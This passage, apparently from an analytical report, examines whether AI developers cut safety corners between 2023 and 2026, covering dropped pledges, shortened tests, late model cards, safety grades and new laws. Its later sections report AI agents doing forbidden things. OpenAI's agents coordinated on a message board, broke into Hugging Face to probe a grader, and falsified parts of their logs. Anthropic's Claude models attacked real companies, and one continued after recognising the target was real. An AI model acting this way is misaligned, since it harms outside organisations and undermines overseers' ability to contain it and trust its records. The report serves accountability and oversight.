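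Companies also found it easier to copy Anthropic's framework than to practice the restraint it called for. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote in its revised framework that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If every developer takes that position, each can wait for the rest. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, so any rival that copied its framework after that would be copying a weaker one.

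The same thing happened on a smaller scale with outside evaluators. Altman quickly pledged to match Anthropic on access, as Amodei's theory predicts, but OpenAI's November agreements fell short of that pledge. So a careful leader can get rivals to make a promise, but there is much weaker evidence that it can get them to accept the burden of keeping it.

Amodei also admits that, although the Race to the Top works better if the careful company is in the lead, being ahead "accelerates the field".

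### Whether Anthropic needs a reckless rival

Shaya Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has managed this tension badly. He joined in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). In it he says he believes that Anthropic was founded on a sincere premise and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he argues that the premise makes compromising on safety easier to justify. If you believe your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and any safety decision that might let a rival overtake it looks dangerous in itself.

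He thinks this explains how the company's strategy changed. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and over time came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

This reasoning works only if the rivals are worse. Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, quotes the letter's central point: the more charitably Anthropic views its competitors, "the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds". According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, Zarkesh therefore worries that the company has an institutional incentive to be pessimistic about its rivals' intentions, especially Altman's. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*, summarises a further charge that pressure from Anthropic may have led OpenAI and Google to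 focus more on AI that improves itself.

Zarkesh's main example is from 22 November, when OpenAI published figures from its models' pre-training that developers usually guard closely, with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He called this "a true olive branch". Amodei gave it one sentence in his essay eight days later, and Zarkesh found this dismissive. He wants the heads of the two companies to talk to each other instead.

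Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, Faisal reports, citing Business Insider. Amodei's essay, published the day before the letter's update, contains a partial reply. He denies that his strategy is a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, and says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The Mythos delay is the best evidence for this. Anthropic's six-week training delay is weaker evidence, since WPXI reports that the company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced it, although the stock was also joining major indexes that day.

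Zarkesh has identified a real incentive, but a belief can be true even when someone has an incentive to hold it. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, and Zarkesh says that Anthropic has historical reasons for its distrust. One curt sentence in a long essay is weak evidence of a bias across a whole company. His argument does show why Anthropic, like OpenAI in the same position, can't be trusted to decide whether its rivals are reckless enough to justify its own speed.

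In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) accepts for the sake of argument that a company might build superintelligence more safely than its competitors, but argues that it would then have an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make building it necessary. Amodei's essay, published eleven days later, proposed legislation to slow frontier development for every company. This partly meets Soares's demand, though Amodei still rejects a halt.

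### Whether safety staff do more harm than good

Remmelt Ellen, a longstanding critic of the large developers, goes further than Zarkesh. He argues that safety work inside them does net harm, even when the people doing it are sincere. In his view, a respected safety team makes a company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers and resist stricter regulation. But the team can't keep up with how fast the company builds larger systems, so its role becomes largely symbolic. Ellen wanted 80,000 Hours to stop presenting jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as hand-picked ways to help the world.

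Liron Shapira makes a related charge, which he calls "tractability washing". In a debate reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), he agreed that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried, but said this makes matters worse because if even they are building AI, it seems acceptable for anybody to build it. His opponent, Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem but would have preferred that nobody was moving towards superintelligence.

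80,000 Hours told Ellen in reply that it did not think technical safety research at these companies was harmful on balance, and that a job there could be the best career step for some of its readers. Other defenders point out that safety staff learn what the company is doing, influence colleagues who build the models and can blow the whistle. Ellen responded by asking when they would ever blow the whistle, if not now.

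Some have since spoken up, mostly around the time they left. Benton wrote about the pressure on safety after leaving Anthropic, and the three researchers OpenAI fired described the company's dealings with auditors. This supports the defenders, because outsiders would know less if these people had never worked there, but the companies also carried on without them, which supports Ellen.

The harm Ellen describes depends a good deal on how many people quit. If one safety researcher leaves OpenAI, the company can replace her and probably won't slow down, but it will lose whatever good she was doing. If the whole safety team quit on the same day, OpenAI would have trouble reassuring customers, recruits and governments. Ellen's argument is therefore much stronger as a case for a collective walkout than as career advice to one person.

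### Safety scores that rise with ability

A company can also appear to make progress on safety when it has only made its models more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) investigated this by combining dozens of models' scores on standard ability tests into a single capability score for each model, using the statistical component that accounted for most of the variation. It then checked how closely this score tracked the same models' results on safety tests. If a safety test ranks the models in nearly the same order as the capability score, it measures little about safety that a test of general ability would not.

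Many safety tests failed this check. Results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, rose strongly with general ability, so a developer could report "safer" models each year without doing any safety research. Other tests passed, including tests of dangerous knowledge, on which more capable models tended to do worse because they knew more.

In 2025, Ren and colleagues published MASK, a test that measures a model's honesty separately from the accuracy of its beliefs. It first establishes what the model believes, then pressures it to say otherwise. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them, and many frontier models lied readily.

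Anthropic anticipated part of this criticism in 2023. It acknowledged a debate about whether training models on human feedback, which also makes them more valuable, "really" was safety research. Anthropic argued that such training did count, because later safety methods built on it. That is a fair reply, since work can serve both purposes. But this overlap means outsiders can't judge a company's safety effort by its spending or headcount, because the same project can be counted as either safety or commercial work.

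Even a good test does little if the developer sets an easy pass mark. When xAI adopted the MASK honesty test in its August 2025 framework, it accepted any dishonesty rate below 50%.

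## Shortened tests, missing reports and dropped promises

xAI's lenient pass mark is not a safety shortcut, because xAI had never committed itself to a stricter one. Critics return most often to six cases from 2023 to 2026, which meet the three conditions for a shortcut to very different degrees.

| Case | Had the developer accepted the step as needed? | Did it skip, shorten or postpone the step? | Was the reason time, money or a rival? |
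|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% computing promise, 2023–24 | Yes | Very probably | Probably |
| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2024–25 | In part | Yes, according to unnamed testers | Probably, though OpenAI credits better methods |
| OpenAI's clause about risky rivals, 2025 | Yes | Not by adding the clause | Yes, by the clause's own wording |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's late card, 2025 | Yes | Yes, by about three weeks | Plausibly |
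| Grok 4's missing card, 2025 | Only loosely | Yes, by about six weeks | Unknown |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause, 2026 | Yes | Not by July 2026, on Anthropic's account | Yes, on Anthropic's account |

### OpenAI's computing promise and its shorter tests

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The pledge was unusually specific, though this fixed amount would have become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI kept buying more.

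The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team the same week, saying it would integrate the group more deeply into its research. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing several unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and had never given it anything close to the promised 20%.

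OpenAI could argue that it had four years to deliver the computing power and had used less than one. But once it closed the team, outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone received the rest. As for motive, computing power spent on safety research can't also train or run a product, and Leike said he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time. His account is not neutral, since he was a party to that dispute. Even so, this case comes closest to meeting the whole test.

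Most of the evidence on testing comes from anonymous sources. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week, before a launch date that managers had already chosen. One source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

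In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time more broadly. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but OpenAI gave some of them less than a week with o3, a far more capable model. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That explanation is reasonable up to a point, because software can repeat in an hour what once took people weeks, but automation helps least with dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

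OpenAI had never promised a minimum testing time, so a short test doesn't meet the first condition by itself, but another of the newspaper's findings does. OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models to see how much harm a determined user could do with them. According to the report, it had done so only in a limited way and on older models. Days later OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that it no longer required those tests for most releases. If the unnamed testers are right about the pressure to launch, OpenAI cut back on promised tests to save time, then dropped the commitment for most releases.

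The same framework introduced the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements after a rival's risky release. As conditions, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

If a rival released a model that explained to amateurs how to make a pathogen, OpenAI could argue that refusing the same questions protects nobody, since anyone it turns away will go to the rival. That argument would be fair if the two models were equally helpful to an attacker, but weaker safeguards would add to the danger if OpenAI's model were better or the rival later withdrew its own. OpenAI itself would judge which was the case. Still, adding the clause skipped no safety step, and OpenAI would break its own policy if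 it used the clause without saying so.

### Google and xAI release models without cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, labelled it experimental, and within days opened it to free users of its chatbot. It had not published a model card, though its researchers had proposed such cards in 2019 and the company had promised governments that it would publish safety reports for its public releases.

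According to Android Police, Google told TechCrunch that it had already finished its safety tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It said it would publish the model card once the model was no longer experimental. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google did not call experimental, had no card either. Google published a six-page card for 2.5 Pro in mid-April, about three weeks after the model's release.

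If Google's account of the testing is true, it postponed only the report. This is less serious than skipping a test, though outsiders could not check the account until they had the report. Google's motive is less clear. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, agreed that the pace of releases was part of keeping up with rivals, but she did not say this was why the model card was late. That April, OpenAI similarly used a label to justify releasing GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model.

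xAI went further in July 2025 and launched Grok 4, its most capable model, without publishing any safety results. Samuel Marks, whose employer Anthropic competes with xAI, called this reckless. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. xAI published a card on 20 August, about six weeks after the launch.

xAI does better than Google on the three-part test, though it seems it should do worse. Google had made a clear promise about reports. xAI had promised governments a safety framework and some openness about how it applied it, but the framework was still a draft for future models. xAI departed from the normal practice of other leading American developers more clearly than it broke its promises. It also gave no explanation that would let anyone judge its motive.

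### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's motive for taking a safety shortcut is on record, but there is no record of a specific step it skipped. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

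Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, explains why. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

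The two lists differ most where the stakes are high. Anthropic thinks a developer whose models could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon should have a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not steal or misuse them. It expects this to require roughly the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop most operations by the most capable states. Anthropic has declined to bind itself to this standard, though it thinks safety requires it. When its own models reach that point, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of misuse.

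It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is managing the risk well. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

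If Anthropic and a careless rival instead reach this level in the same month, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no lead and its rival has no strong safeguards. Critics can reply that this is exactly when a binding promise to stop would matter, but Anthropic thinks this is when stopping alone would do the least good. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has also stated in the policy that it may pause in other circumstances, but this leaves the choice to the company.

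A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Version 3.4 narrowed the second condition. If AI tools made research much faster but a chip shortage slowed it by the same amount, the threshold would not be crossed, because overall progress would not have sped up. METR found a rough doubling at Anthropic, but only on well-specified tasks, so the finding doesn't establish whether the company has reached the threshold.

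Some other revisions strengthened the policy. Anthropic now publishes a report on its overall risks every three to six months. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. Version 3.2 gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But Anthropic must commission a full outside review only when a highly capable model is involved and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

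The timing of an earlier revision makes it look more suspicious. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its stricter safeguards, Anthropic decided that those safeguards did not have to protect the model from sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that a biological attack using the model was more likely to involve many users getting round its safeguards than an employee stealing it. The argument is serious, but a company that had run out of time to secure the model might have made the same one.

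Firm promises also have drawbacks for safety. Anthropic's first policy required comprehensive tests at least every three months as the company improved a model. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months, because the schedule had pushed teams to test often instead of improving their tests. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that he is not enthusiastic about firm commitments made under public or political pressure. The objection is strong when a promise fixes a method that may go out of date, but weaker when a company promises not to release a model until it is safe enough, since that leaves the method open.

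### A 217-page report, and what it is worth

Google's reporting has improved a great deal since its six-page card. For Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026, it published a 14-page card and a 217-page report on safety and security. Google said it could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model was approaching its thresholds for serious help with cyberattacks and for dangerous biological information, or that it could evade human oversight. Google also added assessments of how far AI was automating its own research and of the risk of losing control of a model.

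Zvi welcomed the length but found much of the report frustrating. He often couldn't tell what a score meant, and Google compared Argon with different earlier models at different points, so that Argon always came out ahead. Google wrote in the card that attempts to provoke bad behaviour had "satisfied required launch thresholds", but readers learn little from this about how much went wrong. Google also kept its descriptions of safeguards vague to protect trade secrets. Argon was much better than its predecessors at recognising when it was being tested, and it is unclear how much this affected the results.

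Zvi thought the practical decisions at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had so far been reasonable, even though none of them would commit to anything. This is important evidence against any sweeping claim that developers take shortcuts on safety. Developers have also held models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI did after its security incidents. Because critics collect failures and nobody counts the releases that went to plan, the six cases show that promises are unreliable but can't be used to estimate how often developers break them.

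### How outsiders grade the companies

The broadest comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the fourth edition of a report card that began in 2024. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey it sent them. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators across six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

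eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that no company did better than a C+. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed.

The lowest marks were for existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival or escape human control. No company scored above C−, and Fortune (2025) reported that every company had scored a D or an F in the previous edition. The change is too small to count as progress, given how much the marks depend on the judgement of a few people.

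Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". At OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, the reviewers found a gap between what leaders said in public and how the companies behaved commercially and towards new laws.

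Several of the institute's recommendations address gaps that make shortcuts easier. It told OpenAI to stop letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of internal use before staff used a model widely, rather than afterwards. OpenAI's November description of its process includes a review before wide internal use, so the company has either changed its practice since June or described it more favourably than the panel did. At xAI, the panel found no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. The panel could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against executives' wishes.

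The grades are a rough guide, for several reasons:

- They measure policies, reporting and governance along with technical testing, so a company can gain marks by writing a better document. eWeek notes that they don't certify how safely any particular model behaves.
- Companies that answer the survey can supply evidence that others don't. Only five of the eight in the December 2025 edition did so, according to Fortune.
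- The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so nobody outside can see whether a C reflects agreement or an average of A and F.
- The institute has campaigned for years to slow AI development, and several members of the panel are prominent critics of the companies. Their knowledge is a good reason to include them, but a different panel might have been more generous.

Because of the June cut-off, the grades also leave out the summer's security incidents and the pauses that followed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, already thought that companies had backed away from their commitment to release models only with adequate safety measures. The index's findings on company policies support this view, but they can't establish how often a developer has released a model that its earlier policy would have stopped.

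### Which omissions now break the law

Most of the six cases happened before any law required the missing step. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines large developers by the computing power they use in training and by annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

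Launching Grok 4 without any safety report would break SB 53 today. Google's three-week delay probably would too, although Google might argue that an "experimental" release is exempt. The law exempts access that a developer gives mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate the model, but a free release to the general public is hard to describe that way.

SB 53 does much less about the other cases. It sets no minimum length for a test, so a developer can still give testers only a few days unless its own framework promises more. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's rewrite was the kind of change the law permits. The law doesn't cover a pledge of computing power to a research team unless the developer put it in the framework or the pledge was misleading when it was made.

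SB 53 makes each developer's own promises enforceable, so ambiguous wording can now help a developer legally. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released it without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company's framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Whether the release broke the law depends on which reading is right.

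The European Union requires more in principle. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with up-to-date methods, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An implausibly short test could break these rules, since developers must test properly as well as report the testing. But the full reports go to the Commission's AI Office, so the public may never learn how thorough the tests were.

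New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. An auditor of this kind could have checked whether OpenAI had run the tests it had promised on specially trained models. For now, answers to such questions depend on unnamed sources.

These duties may explain part of the improvement in reporting. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, and Google published its long report on Argon after both sets of rules had begun to apply. If legal pressure produced the reports, that is a good reason to keep the laws, because the companies might not publish such reports without them.

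Enforcement has barely begun. The claims in California's lawsuit against OpenAI have not been proven, but the suit may reveal the kind of internal messages missing from the earlier cases.

Congress could also override much of the state law before courts have interpreted it. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. The bill would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and test results, get independent evaluations or report incidents. He says it would undo most of the laws in California, Illinois and New York. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could ask for an order to stop a model's training. The secretary would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and the order would expire after 45 days.

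Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has good reason not to want the Trump administration to have wide discretion over it. He thinks the natural solution is to leave the power with the states. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state law. A developer that successfully lobbies for a weak rule has fewer steps it can be accused of skipping, although the lobbying itself is not a safety shortcut.

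### Contracts that stop staff from talking

For now, evidence of shortcuts comes mainly from staff, and some of their contracts discourage them from giving it. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a clause in the contracts of some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain that bans them for life from criticising the company. Two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work drew public attention to the clause on 21 October 2026. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, said he had raised it formally in September and nothing had changed.

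Google told staff on 30 October that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. It has removed the lifetime ban from new contracts but has not changed existing ones. British law voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety. But a researcher who thinks a test was too short may not know whether reporting it would be protected, and would have to risk a dispute with Google to find out.

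The clause makes a safety shortcut less likely to come to light, although Google did not skip any safety step by including it. Other developers have used similar terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, gave up shares to remain free to criticise it. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use such agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

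## The 2026 incidents with the companies' own AI agents

Staff are no longer the only source of evidence about safety shortcuts. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves) got into other organisations' computers during safety tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies published detailed accounts, and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' records. This evidence is a better test of whether the companies take shortcuts than anonymous recollections are, although the companies wrote much of it themselves.

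The break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests. Developers run these tests to learn the worst a model could do in an attacker's hands, so they turn off the filters that stop customers from using it for attacks. With the filters on, a dangerous model might refuse every task and look harmless, so turning them off is part of the test rather than a shortcut. But the developer then relies mainly on the sandbox to contain a model it has told to break into systems, so a weak sandbox matters much more than in an ordinary test.

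### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, collected passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories. They also took over resources belonging to customers of two other firms. One model did most of this. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent, used it only for internal research and never intended to release it. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards played a smaller part.

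The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the model receives a description of a software flaw and must turn it into a working attack, then retrieve a secret code as proof. Some tasks are impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents with hopeless tasks looked for ways to cheat. Training had made this more likely, because OpenAI's software had sometimes rewarded the model for getting results through parts of the system it was not meant to touch.

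OpenAI had several warnings:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet, partly by using information that other agents had left for them. | At about this time, an internal team noticed the message-passing and the forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | Agents in ExploitGym probed the research network. | Responders traced an alert to the test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
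| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out a service that many research jobs shared. | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found. |
| 7–8 July | Agents reached the internet again. | OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity tests about a day earlier. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI did not notice. |

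So some people at OpenAI knew of the weakness by late May. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know in early July that agents had built a message board, or understand why it mattered. United, by contrast, had warned its own pilots about the approach to Dulles.

The most important missing protection was monitoring. OpenAI had focused on reading the reasoning of models that its staff used for coding, and paid much less attention to research jobs such as these tests. It estimates that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI expanded the monitors after learning what the agents had done.

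Two decisions look most like shortcuts. On 27 June staff let the test continue after tracing suspicious activity to it, and on 7 July OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken control of a shared service. However, OpenAI introduced its thirty-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity only after the break-in, so it is hard to show that either decision broke a standard the company had already accepted. It is also unclear whether staff were protecting a schedule or thought a hacking test was supposed to produce strange behaviour. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. According to CyberScoop, the company concluded that alignment failed as much as security did.

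Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to discover agents attacking its own systems. More than two and a half hours after that alert, agents were still active and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI connected the two incidents and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role the next day.

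### What METR could investigate

OpenAI invited METR to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They drew on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

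The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the secret code for any task, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to evade. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

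METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined, making it look as though they had run different commands. OpenAI says in its report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and the two findings are hard to reconcile. The difference matters because developers increasingly depend on such records to catch misbehaviour.

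METR's investigation can't show whether OpenAI took a shortcut, because METR set out to explain the agents' behaviour, not why OpenAI's staff kept the test running. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also pointed out how short a period the outside researchers had been asked to study.

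OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also says it knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of its judgements while drafting. METR stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with legal powers would not have had to worry about being invited back.

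A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of METR's report made a similar point, blaming OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has, and legislation to compel it for serious incidents if companies refused. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the worst incidents, METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, with access to the models and their training data.

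### Anthropic's open internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had led to break-ins at three real organisations. The tests used environments from an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

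The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, the model reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.
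- An internal research model broke into a third company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring it uses on public versions of Claude. It says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, which also explains why it left them off in a test of what the models could do. The avoidable failure was that nobody checked whether the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic accepts that it might have caught the problem sooner by checking the connections beforehand, watching the tests as they ran or reading the records more thoroughly.

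The open connection looks like an error rather than a result of haste. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it, and Anthropic's account contains no sign that anyone skipped a planned check to save time. But Anthropic could easily have found the problem earlier. The review started on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the following day, so the effort it required hardly explains why break-ins dating back to April went unnoticed until a rival's became public.

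Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents but about three months after the earliest one. When it published its account, it was still trying to reach one organisation. The other two had not detected the intrusions and might never have known about them without Anthropic's review. Anthropic deserves credit for telling them and for publishing findings that outsiders would have struggled to uncover.

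Anthropic says the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is reasonable for the internal research model's run, because the model stopped once it understood its situation. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company after recognising that the company was real.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Meta had disclosed similar sandbox escapes in its internal tests. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity testing, most of them by Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities. When several developers have the same weakness, the cause may be a gap in the whole field's knowledge, though competition could also have led them all to rush.

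### Another escape in September

OpenAI had strengthened its containment by September, but it had another failure on the 20th. A research model in training used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Monitoring worked this time, but the network boundary failed and OpenAI took hours to halt the work.

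OpenAI already knew that it needed a faster way to stop agents, since its August report described new tools for halting tests quickly as still under development. According to its *Path to Astra*, it restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August, two days after publishing that report. It did not announce Control Room, its system for stopping research jobs, until November.

OpenAI resumed training without such a tool, though it had accepted that it needed better ways to stop agents. This comes closer to a shortcut than anything else in these incidents, but it doesn't fully meet the test. The August plan was mainly about stopping tests, not training runs, and OpenAI had not promised to wait until the tools were ready. It also hasn't said whether the downsides of waiting affected its decision.

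OpenAI disclosed the September incident within days. It also disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, as NPR reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). A developer's containment failures can therefore affect organisations that have no connection with AI research.

### The pauses and the new rules

OpenAI interrupted its own model development in response to the July break-in. It stopped ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, along with models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, as Help Net Security reported, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In mid-August many jobs involving Astra were still waiting for more secure environments. OpenAI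 said it was moving safety and alignment work into those environments first.

After the September incident, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. It resumed training on 1 October, about a week later, with the models cut off from the internet.

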